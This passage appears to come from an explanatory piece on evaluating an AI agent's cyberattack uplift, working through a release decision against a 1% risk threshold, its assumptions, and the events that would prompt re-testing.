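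Suppose the developer had decided beforehand not to release anything that might give a beginner more than a 1% chance of success. The central estimate is below that limit, but the range extends well above it. The developer could reasonably offer the tools only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and find out more before releasing them to everyone. More runs of the existing test would help little, because over half of the uncertainty comes from getting past defenders. The next experiment should therefore put the agent in a network with people or software trying to stop it.

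The judgement assumes that the test tasks resemble real software, that attackers have no easier pathway, that the number of attempts stays at about 200, and that nobody steals the weights. It also assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. If one improvement could help an attacker at several steps, the upper end should be higher than 3%. The evaluator should test again after six months, or sooner if any of the following happens:

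- The developer releases a new version of the model, raises its token limit, or gives it a new kind of access, such as an internet connection.
- Someone publishes a tool or scaffold that helps with getting past defenders, or one that raises the success rate at building attacks above 50%.
- Transcripts show agents using tools that were not on the evaluator's list.
- The developer learns of a real attack that follows the pathway, or of one that follows a pathway the evaluator had not considered.
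- Attempts become much more common, even if few of them succeed.
- Someone outside the company obtains the weights, which would make the restriction to approved customers useless.
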